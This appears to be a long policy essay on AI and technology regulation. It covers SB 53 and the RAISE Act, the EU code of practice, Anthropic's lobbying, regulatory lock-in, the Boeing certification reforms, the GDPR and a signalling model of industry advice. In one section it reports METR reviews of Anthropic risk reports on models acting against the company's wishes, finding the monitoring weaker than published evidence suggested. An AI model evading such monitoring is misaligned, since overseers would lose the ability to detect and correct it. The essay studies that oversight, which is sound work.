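| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million for each violation |

Under SB 1047, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

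OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject instead. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments that would let companies choose their own precautions and have the state punish them mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. Legislators met several of its requests in August, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it anyway, objecting that it covered only the largest and costliest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

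The veto could have gained the companies a delay at most, because Newsom also appointed a group of experts to advise on a new law. The experts recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. According to Steptoe, SB 53 reflects their work, and it left out a "kill switch" and third-party audits that had appeared in earlier proposals.

Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law in July 2025, days before Wiener added the main safety duties to SB 53. The company asked legislators to require large developers to publish a framework and a system card, to forbid false statements about compliance, and to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does all of this. But the governor's experts had published their report in June, so Wiener could have written much the same bill without Anthropic. Anthropic's support may have done more to get the bill signed than to shape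 its contents.

OpenAI got less of what it wanted. It had asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under SB 53, the state can accept federal rules in place of its own incident reports, but this doesn't exempt a company from the rest of the law. The bill became law despite opposition from several technology trade associations.

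Amodei has since written, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor" in its strength. This may well be true, but the negotiations were private. It is also compatible with Anthropic having helped narrow SB 1047 a year earlier.

### New York copies California

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. One of its sponsors was Assemblyman Alex Bores, whose congressional campaign the AI super PACs later fought over. The original text barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million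 for repeat violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the ban on deployment and cut the largest penalty to $3 million. Hochul understated these changes when she called them "clarifications" in her memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. She signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

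Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. There was also an ordinary argument for the changes, since companies can comply more easily with two nearly identical state laws than with two different ones. But that argument does not explain why New York adopted California's text, which was the weaker of the two and which California had no reason to change.

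The sponsors kept some of what they wanted. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so New York could tighten some duties without passing another statute. But Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, a concession similar to California's.

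### The EU code, draft by draft

Independent chairs, rather than companies, drafted the EU code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final version of 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions special workshops for model developers alongside the general survey.

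The safety chapter lost some content during drafting. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider. The final code requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies had complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, so the change suited them, but nobody has shown that they caused it. The drafts are also hard to compare. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns that unchanged passages may simply be ones the chairs had not yet addressed.

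Companies also failed to block some provisions they opposed. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the third draft's compulsory outside risk assessments. The final code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The copyright chapter became stricter at the last stage, when, according to Freshfields, the chairs replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments.

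Both sides complained about the result. IAPP reports that CCIA Europe still found the code overly prescriptive. A group of members of the European Parliament thought it narrowed the Act. They also protested that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on it. If so, the companies had a last chance to object to the draft, and elected legislators did not.

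OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to demonstrate this in some other way. The number of signatures is weak evidence that companies got what they wanted, because a company might sign a code it dislikes to avoid a harder argument with the regulator, as with the JTC 21 standards.

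### What it means to enforce a company's own promises

SB 53 holds a company to a safety framework it wrote itself. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test every model each month for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer skips a month, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A second developer that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and runs none has arguably complied, even though it did less testing than the first.

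SB 53 limits this problem in a few ways. A framework must cover certain topics, such as how the company sets thresholds and protects its model weights, and the company must not make false or misleading statements about its compliance. The company can rewrite the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so regulators and journalists can see what was removed. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for a framework to meet.

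So a careful company has a reason to promise less, and at least one appears to have done so. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its scaling policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

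Anthropic also loosened its scaling policy. In the third version, it describes some precautions but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it calls the goals in its safety roadmaps "not hard commitments". It also promised for the first time to publish regular risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who follows these policies closely, thinks this is a bad trade. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy mattered because it bound the company, and that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself.

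It is hard to say how much SB 53 influenced this. Anthropic's wording suggests the reason was competition, since a company that stops alone may just be replaced by a less careful rival. That reason would apply even if no law existed.

Enforcing companies' own frameworks still has advantages. In 2025, regulators knew too little about testing AI models to write detailed requirements that would last. A company can update its framework as methods improve, and the public can compare it with other companies' frameworks. The law has also begun to change company documents. METR (2025) published a free framework template with sections on "similarly safe or safer models" and "safety and security model reports", both terms from the EU code.

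### Are company-written assessments any good?

Anthropic's risk reports are the best test so far, because the company let METR review several of them. The October 2026 review covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against its wishes. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training that Anthropic relied on.

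They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR found similar faults in an earlier report. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Even if Anthropic had picked those 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17 percent of their colleagues might have disagreed, since

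(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November review of Anthropic's August report on the same subject, again agrees that the catastrophic risk had been low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. A company that writes its own threshold can revise it as its models approach it. The company may have good scientific reasons for the revision, but outsiders need to see the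 evidence to judge them.

METR had extensive access to private data for the November work, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders saw only part of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the material could help other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review altogether, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

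All of these reviews concern one company, which chose to let critics in, so they can't show whether other developers write better or worse assessments. They do show that a company can reach a conclusion its reviewers agree with, but on evidence they consider inadequate. A regulator who read only the conclusion would miss that. Neither California nor New York requires this kind of review.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge are more suspicious of company safety work. They argue that companies can use evaluations, benchmarks and similar practices to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They also argue that techniques such as synthetic data, which companies present as protecting privacy or reducing bias, can help move a company's activities outside existing law. SB 53 partly fits this account, because the state adopted the companies' own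 documents when it might have set limits. The paper explains how safety work could serve this purpose but does not measure whether it weakened any law. The METR reviews complicate the argument, since critics could find the flaws in Anthropic's reasoning only because the company had written it down.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Federal legislation could replace much of this state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, the largest developers would have faced mandatory audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

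Anthropic published its own framework for a federal law the same month. It asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. The rules would cover companies that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz (2026)). The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that any preemption of state law should be "surgical". In the full framework, it added that complying with federal law should not give a company immunity under state law (Anthropic (2026)).

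In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also displace some state laws.

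The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53, where they help define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and describe. The draft used them to limit when the government could act. A definition that is broad enough for a disclosure law can be very narrow as a test for stopping a release, especially with "imminent" added, because officials would have to show the danger before anything had happened.

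The June framework named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. According to Politico, the draft bill let the government block a model over only the first three. METR would soon say that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold for the fourth. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

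Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

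This is an accusation of corrosive capture, in which a company gets rules weakened. It is better documented than most such accusations because the leak lets readers compare what Anthropic asked for in public with what it circulated in private. But a discussion draft is an opening position, and this one also contained new duties that no federal law imposes. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

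### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Six weeks later, Anthropic faced the opposite accusation. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing" the frontier of AI. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. In October 2025, Sacks had also accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy.

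The charge has some merit. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has started working with embedded evaluators, so complying with the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. A limit on the pace of AI development might also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins. If every leading developer had to slow down together, they could all save money on computing and staff, the sort of benefit Stigler thought industries wanted from regulation.

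The case against it seems stronger to me than the case for it on present evidence, though neither is conclusive.

The waiting period would most restrict the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 was arguably Anthropic. Start-ups would be exempt if Congress used the size thresholds in the June framework. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests it was not trying to exploit a lead. According to Amodei, the White House had endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so Anthropic was not alone in supporting that part of the plan.

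Other companies' positions do not settle the question. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed Amodei's more general call in September for a slowdown. Rivals would be unlikely to support a plan that helped only Anthropic, but they might support one that helped all of them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the detailed November proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

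No legal text has changed. Sacks's charge and the safety advocates' charge about the October draft are both predictions about who would benefit from a law that does not exist.

Congress has so far refused to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders want a bill, though Trump could veto it. Until one passes, California's law stays in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

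## Do weak early rules stay weak?

Legislators can pass a modest law on AI or driverless cars now and plan to strengthen it when they know more. Governments sometimes tighten weak early rules. But in the best-documented case, aircraft certification, Congress acted only after two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA carried out several of the reforms late.

Weak protection for the public can persist after an early rule, and so can an advantage for firms that were already established when the rule arrived, but the two don't always go together. A strict rule can protect established firms by making it expensive for new firms to enter the market, while a weak one may favour nobody in particular.

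### Why an early rule is hard to change

An early rule is entrenched when it persists because it has become hard to change, whatever its merits. One reason is that companies have already spent money complying with it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi as saying that large US textile firms stopped asking for changes to the workplace limit for cotton dust once they complied with it, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. If compliance costs $10 million, a firm that has already paid gets nothing back when the rule is repealed, but every new rival saves the full amount. Viscusi was describing a burdensome rule, but a company that has built its products and tests around a lax one also has reason to defend it, since a stricter rule would make it pay again.

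Federal preemption makes a weak rule harder to challenge, because no state can try a stricter one and show that it works. California could replace its 2018 driverless-car rules because no federal driving standard prevented it.

Companies also defend rules that protect them legally. If the European Commission stops recognizing a standard it now considers too weak, every company relying on that standard loses its presumption of conformity at once.

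Finally, an agency may not have the staff to revise a rule. Congress wanted new airworthiness standards for electric aircraft engines by May 2027. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the deadline was at risk because government cuts had sidelined the advisory body responsible for the work, according to Weitering (2026).

Dickinson adds that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and let rules go out of date, a problem known as ossification. The concern is fair, but the EPA still revised most of its air-toxics rules after finalizing them. Slow procedures also make it harder to repeal a good rule.

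Economists have a model of how an early choice can become permanent. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur imagined people choosing one after another between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose some people prefer technology B by 10 points, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. Once technology A leads by more than

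10 / 0.1 = 100 adopters,

even the people who prefer B will choose A. A run of chance early choices can therefore settle the matter for good, even if B would have served everyone better in the end.

Arthur's model fits a technical standard that suppliers and test laboratories have built their work around, but it fits law in general poorly. In the model, people are stuck because nobody gains by switching alone. A government can make everyone switch on the same day, as Sweden did in 1967 when it changed from driving on the left to driving on the right. When a government leaves a weak rule in place, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of staff or opposition from those who would lose by a change. Early rules also don't come about mainly by chance, because companies lobby for them.

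### Do established firms keep their advantage?

Drug approval provides the longest record. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,080 new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Drugs that entered their market later waited longer for approval. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months. Because the measure is logarithmic, going from first place to second counts as much as going from second to fourth.

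The researchers think pressure from patients explains this pattern better than capture does, although the pattern looks like favouritism towards incumbents. People with an untreatable disease press the FDA hard for the first drug and have less reason to press for the fifth. The pattern also depended heavily on the disease and not on the firm, and one would expect the firm to matter if companies had captured the FDA.

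Carpenter had already worked out the logic in a mathematical model. The regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety and finds approvals hard to reverse, so it keeps asking for data until the benefit of approving outweighs both the apparent danger and the value of waiting to learn more. Pressure from patients raises the benefit of approving, so the first drug gets approved sooner, even if a later one is better. Companies that submit many products also get quicker decisions because the regulator knows them well, and this can happen even if their safety record is below average. Established companies do better in the basic model even though no company has any political influence, so finding that they do better in practice isn't enough to show that they have captured the regulator.

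The drug study covers only products that the FDA eventually approved, so it can't show whether the agency also refused late entrants more often.

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device is at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that these pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of 7.2 months costs upwards of 7 percent of the total expense of launching a high-risk device. The novelty of the technology made little difference to approval times, but they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. The pioneer seems to wait while the regulator works out what to ask, and its competitors then benefit from that work. Small firms were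 less likely to be pioneers.

An early deployer has to wait for regulators to work out how to test its product only if it needs their approval first. Most American driverless-car companies need no federal approval, so they can operate while NHTSA works out how to test their cars.

Looser rules can also help newcomers. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers which found that deregulating medical devices helped small firms and those with less regulatory experience. The institute, which generally favours deregulation, adds that looser rules can make products safer. If so, some of the old requirements protected established firms but not patients.

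### Large firms after the EU's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations use personal data, gave large firms an advantage that mostly faded within months. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting, measuring audiences and connecting to social media. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

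| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between websites and all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Links between websites and advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration, all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration, advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped suppliers but tended to keep the largest, so Google and Facebook gained share. Three-quarters of the fall in links to suppliers happened within two days of the deadline, which makes causes other than the law unlikely. Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites, not their users, were choosing the big suppliers. The big suppliers did not need to lobby for this, since a cautious website may trust a well-known supplier to keep it out of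 legal trouble.

The figures for the end of the year are less reliable. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, and the researchers had no clean group of unaffected sites to compare them with. They also counted links, not prices or revenue. Authorities issued few fines in 2018, none of them in this industry, so websites may have gone back to smaller suppliers because they had stopped worrying about penalties. The advantage lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, so it might have lasted elsewhere too with strict enforcement.

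### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the practice to the 1920s. In 1998 an advisory committee that had sought the industry's views recommended giving this authority to whole companies, and the FAA adopted the idea in 2005. The Boeing unit that holds this authority can certify designs, production and finished aircraft.

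There were warnings that the FAA could not supervise delegation properly. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee such units. Employee unions also objected to expanding the program. Congress nevertheless told the FAA in 2018 to make full use of delegation and to measure its progress in speeding up certification.

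A Boeing 737 MAX crashed a few weeks later, and another crashed in March 2019. Investigators traced the crashes partly to flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. The Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee called the FAA's review of the aircraft grossly insufficient and blamed conflicts of interest in the delegation system, among other causes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020.

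By March 2023 the FAA had carried out some parts of the Act and was late with others, as its acting head told the Senate (Nolen 2023, *Implementation and Oversight of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*). The table shows what happened to the main reforms of delegation and oversight after that date.

| What the 2020 Act did or required | Progress |
|---|---|
| Repeal the 2018 targets that favoured delegation | Immediate |
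| FAA approval of individual members of company units | In place for some types of unit by March 2023 |
| No interference with those members | A policy by March 2023, but slow handling of complaints in 2024 |
| An expert panel within 30 days | Set up in December 2022, with a report in February 2024 |
| A rule on safety management systems by about January 2023 | Final rule in 2024 |
| Disclosure of safety-critical information by manufacturers | Proposed rule in January 2024 |

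A safety management system is a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. To meet an international requirement, the FAA began work in 2014 on a rule that would make manufacturers have one, but it had not proposed the rule by 2021. Meanwhile, it encouraged them to follow an industry standard voluntarily, much as NHTSA relied on voluntary self-assessments for driverless cars. By March 2023 the FAA had accepted systems from only five design and manufacturing organisations. The binding rule took about ten years, and might have taken longer if Congress had not ordered it.

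The last item in the table may be unfinished. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed that manufacturers seeking or holding approval for an airliner design disclose safety-critical information, but no final rule appears to have followed.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). But a month later, the Inspector General found that the FAA was still slow to resolve allegations that Boeing had unduly pressured the Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf. FAA managers had started a request to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing about investigations into such allegations (DOT OIG, 2024).

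Congress changed the law substantially but did not end delegation. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it gave the whole job back to Boeing (FAA, 2026).

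Alternating the weeks was a sensible test and gave much better evidence than a promise from Boeing. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and the announcement gives no figures. The test also covered only the inspection of finished aircraft, while the fault in the 737 MAX was in its design, which the FAA had approved.

Pressure for speed has also returned. Under a bill text dated February (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the FAA would have to set standard timelines and report each year on how well it met them. Congress repealed similar performance measures in 2020.

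### A certificate from 1967

The crashes did much less to change another old arrangement, under which the FAA can approve a new version of an aircraft by amending its original certificate, without certifying the whole aircraft again. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in December 1967, and such a certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. Boeing had obtained a dozen amendments for new versions by 2021. The changed parts generally have to meet current requirements, but the FAA can waive some of them if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety.

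In 2020 Congress ordered a study of whether certificates should have an age limit, but did not impose one. It did bar the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing could not get its last two 737 MAX versions certified in time, so Congress exempted them on condition that the whole MAX fleet get other safety improvements. The FAA certified the larger of the two, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, which triggered those requirements (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

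The exemption shows how a product can make a rule hard to change. By 2022 Boeing had designed the aircraft, airlines had ordered it, and pilots had trained on its close relatives. Pilots who move between versions may also make fewer mistakes if the cockpits work alike, which was a safety argument for the exemption. The aircraft did improve, and Boeing (2026) describes a better system for measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, the reading that had been false in both crashes. An old certificate can therefore last for decades while the aircraft built under it becomes safer.

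### Tighter rules without a disaster

Authorities enforcing the GDPR got tougher on cookies, the small files that let websites and their suppliers recognise a browser, even though nobody had died. The law was strict on paper from the start, requiring users to opt in before a site could rely on their consent. But most sites that asked for consent offered a choice between "OK" and "More Options", and sites loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. At first, authorities published critical reports but fined nobody over cookies, and Johnson and colleagues write that the industry set its own norms in the meantime.

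The French regulator, CNIL, ended this period in December 2020 by fining Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. The researchers' data end in 2018, so we can't tell from them how much websites changed their behaviour afterwards.

This was easier than reforming aircraft certification because CNIL could enforce the existing law and outsiders could prove the violations. Anyone with the right software can see which cookies a site loads before a visitor agrees to them. Even so, the first fines took two and a half years, and in a 2020 survey 21 of 30 European data-protection authorities said they had too little money, staff or technology.

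With aircraft, Boeing and the FAA held the evidence until the crashes forced its disclosure. A regulator that can measure failures as they happen may act before a disaster, which is a reason to require incident reports even in an otherwise weak rule. But evidence does not always lead to stricter rules. Congress encouraged more delegation despite the 2015 audit, and the FAA gave Boeing more authority based on the eight months of inspection data.

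Scheduled reviews are an alternative to waiting for a disaster, but they do little without people to carry them out, as the electric-engine standards show. Rivals can also force a revision. For example, Google and Uber helped open Michigan's driverless-taxi law to technology companies, but they wanted access to the market, not stricter safety rules. A rival will push for more protection only when it expects to meet the stricter rule more cheaply than its competitors.

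### The rules nobody studies

The 737 MAX is well documented because it crashed. Congress held hearings, prosecutors and auditors investigated, and researchers could read the results. A weak rule that causes no visible disaster produces far fewer documents, whether it is harmless or doing unnoticed damage.

This can badly distort any estimate of how often governments correct weak rules. Suppose there are 100 of them. Ten fail visibly, and governments tighten eight of those ten. The other 90 never make the news, and governments quietly tighten nine. The true rate of correction is

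(8 + 9) / 100 = 17 percent,

but a researcher who studies only the ten famous failures will put it at 80 percent. The same researcher will also conclude that reform takes a disaster, although nine of the 17 reforms happened without one.

The cases here have the same problem, because they were chosen partly for their good evidence. They show that reform after a disaster can be slow and partial, and that authorities can get tougher without a disaster, but they don't show how common either is.

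A better study would list a set of rules on the day they were adopted and follow all of them, including the dull ones. The research on EPA's air-toxics rules comes close but does not establish how many later revisions made a rule stricter. For AI, a researcher could start now with the safety frameworks that companies must publish in California and record each time a company or the state changes what the frameworks require.

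## When does it help to let regulated companies advise or draft?

A regulator gains most from a company's input when the company knows far more than the regulator does and wants nearly the same rule. If the company wants a much looser rule, the regulator may do better to ignore the input and guess. Economists have worked out when each approach is better in a simple case, but a real regulator seldom knows how far a company's wishes differ from its own. It therefore needs ways to check or counter what companies tell it, and researchers have tested few of these well.

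Regulators have strong reason to ask companies for advice, especially when a technology is new. EPA could not have set its air-toxics limits without the plants' own figures. Companies also know which tests are feasible and which measure the wrong thing. Carmakers were right to tell NHTSA that sudden jerks are a poor measure of safety.

But the same letter asked NHTSA to let companies certify their own safety cases. A regulator has to separate the points that draw on a company's knowledge from those that serve its interests.

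### How much is biased advice worth?

The standard model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, an expert who knows the facts advises a decision-maker who doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a regulator must decide how many minutes a stalled driverless car may block a road before the company has to move it. The right limit is somewhere between 0 and 60 minutes, and the regulator thinks every value equally likely. The company knows the right limit from its records of earlier stalls. To keep the numbers simple, let 60 minutes equal 1. Call the right limit θ and the limit in the final rule a. The regulator's loss is

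(a − θ)²,

so a limit that is twice as far off is four times as bad. The company's loss is

(a − θ − b)²,

where b is its bias, the amount by which it wants the limit to exceed the right one. A company with b = 0.05 wants 3 extra minutes, and a company with b = 0.3 wants 18.

The regulator can't simply trust the company's figure. If it did, a company with b = 0.05 would add 3 minutes to the true figure. If the regulator learned to subtract 3, the company would add 6, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the two sides can settle only on vaguer advice, in which the company names a range and the regulator picks a limit to suit it. In this example, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, because otherwise a company near the boundary would do better by naming the wrong range.

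With b = 0.05, the three messages in the most informative advice are "0 to 8 minutes", "8 to 28" and "28 to 60". The regulator sets the limit at the midpoint of the reported range, so at 4, 18 or 44 minutes. If the right limit is exactly 8, the company wants 11, which is 7 minutes from both 4 and 18, so it gains nothing by lying. A fourth range would not fit, because each range has to be 12 minutes longer than the last and four would need more than 72 minutes.

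The ranges are shortest at the strict end. The regulator learns much more when the company says the limit must be under 8 minutes than when it asks for a loose limit, because a company that asks for a strict limit is arguing against its own interest.

The average squared error within a range of length L is L²/12, and the right limit falls in that range with probability L. The regulator's expected loss with three messages is therefore

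(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 ≈ 0.016.

Without advice, the regulator would choose 30 minutes and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it let the company set the limit, the limit would always be 3 minutes too long, for a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025.

With b = 0.3, even two ranges would have to differ in length by 72 minutes, so the regulator could not believe anything the company told it. If the company sets the limit itself, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09, slightly more than the loss from the regulator's uninformed guess.

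| Who decides | Expected loss, b = 0.05 | Expected loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The regulator, after the best possible advice | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| The company | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| The company, up to a ceiling | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared taking advice with handing over the decision and found that handing over is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, advice becomes worthless once the company's bias, b, reaches 0.25, while letting the company decide beats guessing until b reaches about 0.29. So whenever the company's advice is worth hearing, the regulator would do even better to adopt the company's rule. If the regulator keeps the decision, the company gives vaguer advice, and the lost information hurts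 the regulator more than the company's bias would.

That is a surprisingly strong argument for letting companies draft, and the last row of the table strengthens it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how much freedom to give an AI agent whose aims may differ from its user's, and the same mathematics applies to a regulator and a company. The paper's result implies that the regulator should let the company choose any limit up to 1 − b. For the company that wants 18 extra minutes, the ceiling would be 42 minutes. The company would still set some limits 18 minutes too long, but the loss would fall to 0.054, well below the loss from an uninformed guess.

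California's SB 53 sets no such ceiling for AI developers' safety frameworks. Under this model, that is reasonable only if developers want nearly the same precautions as the public does.

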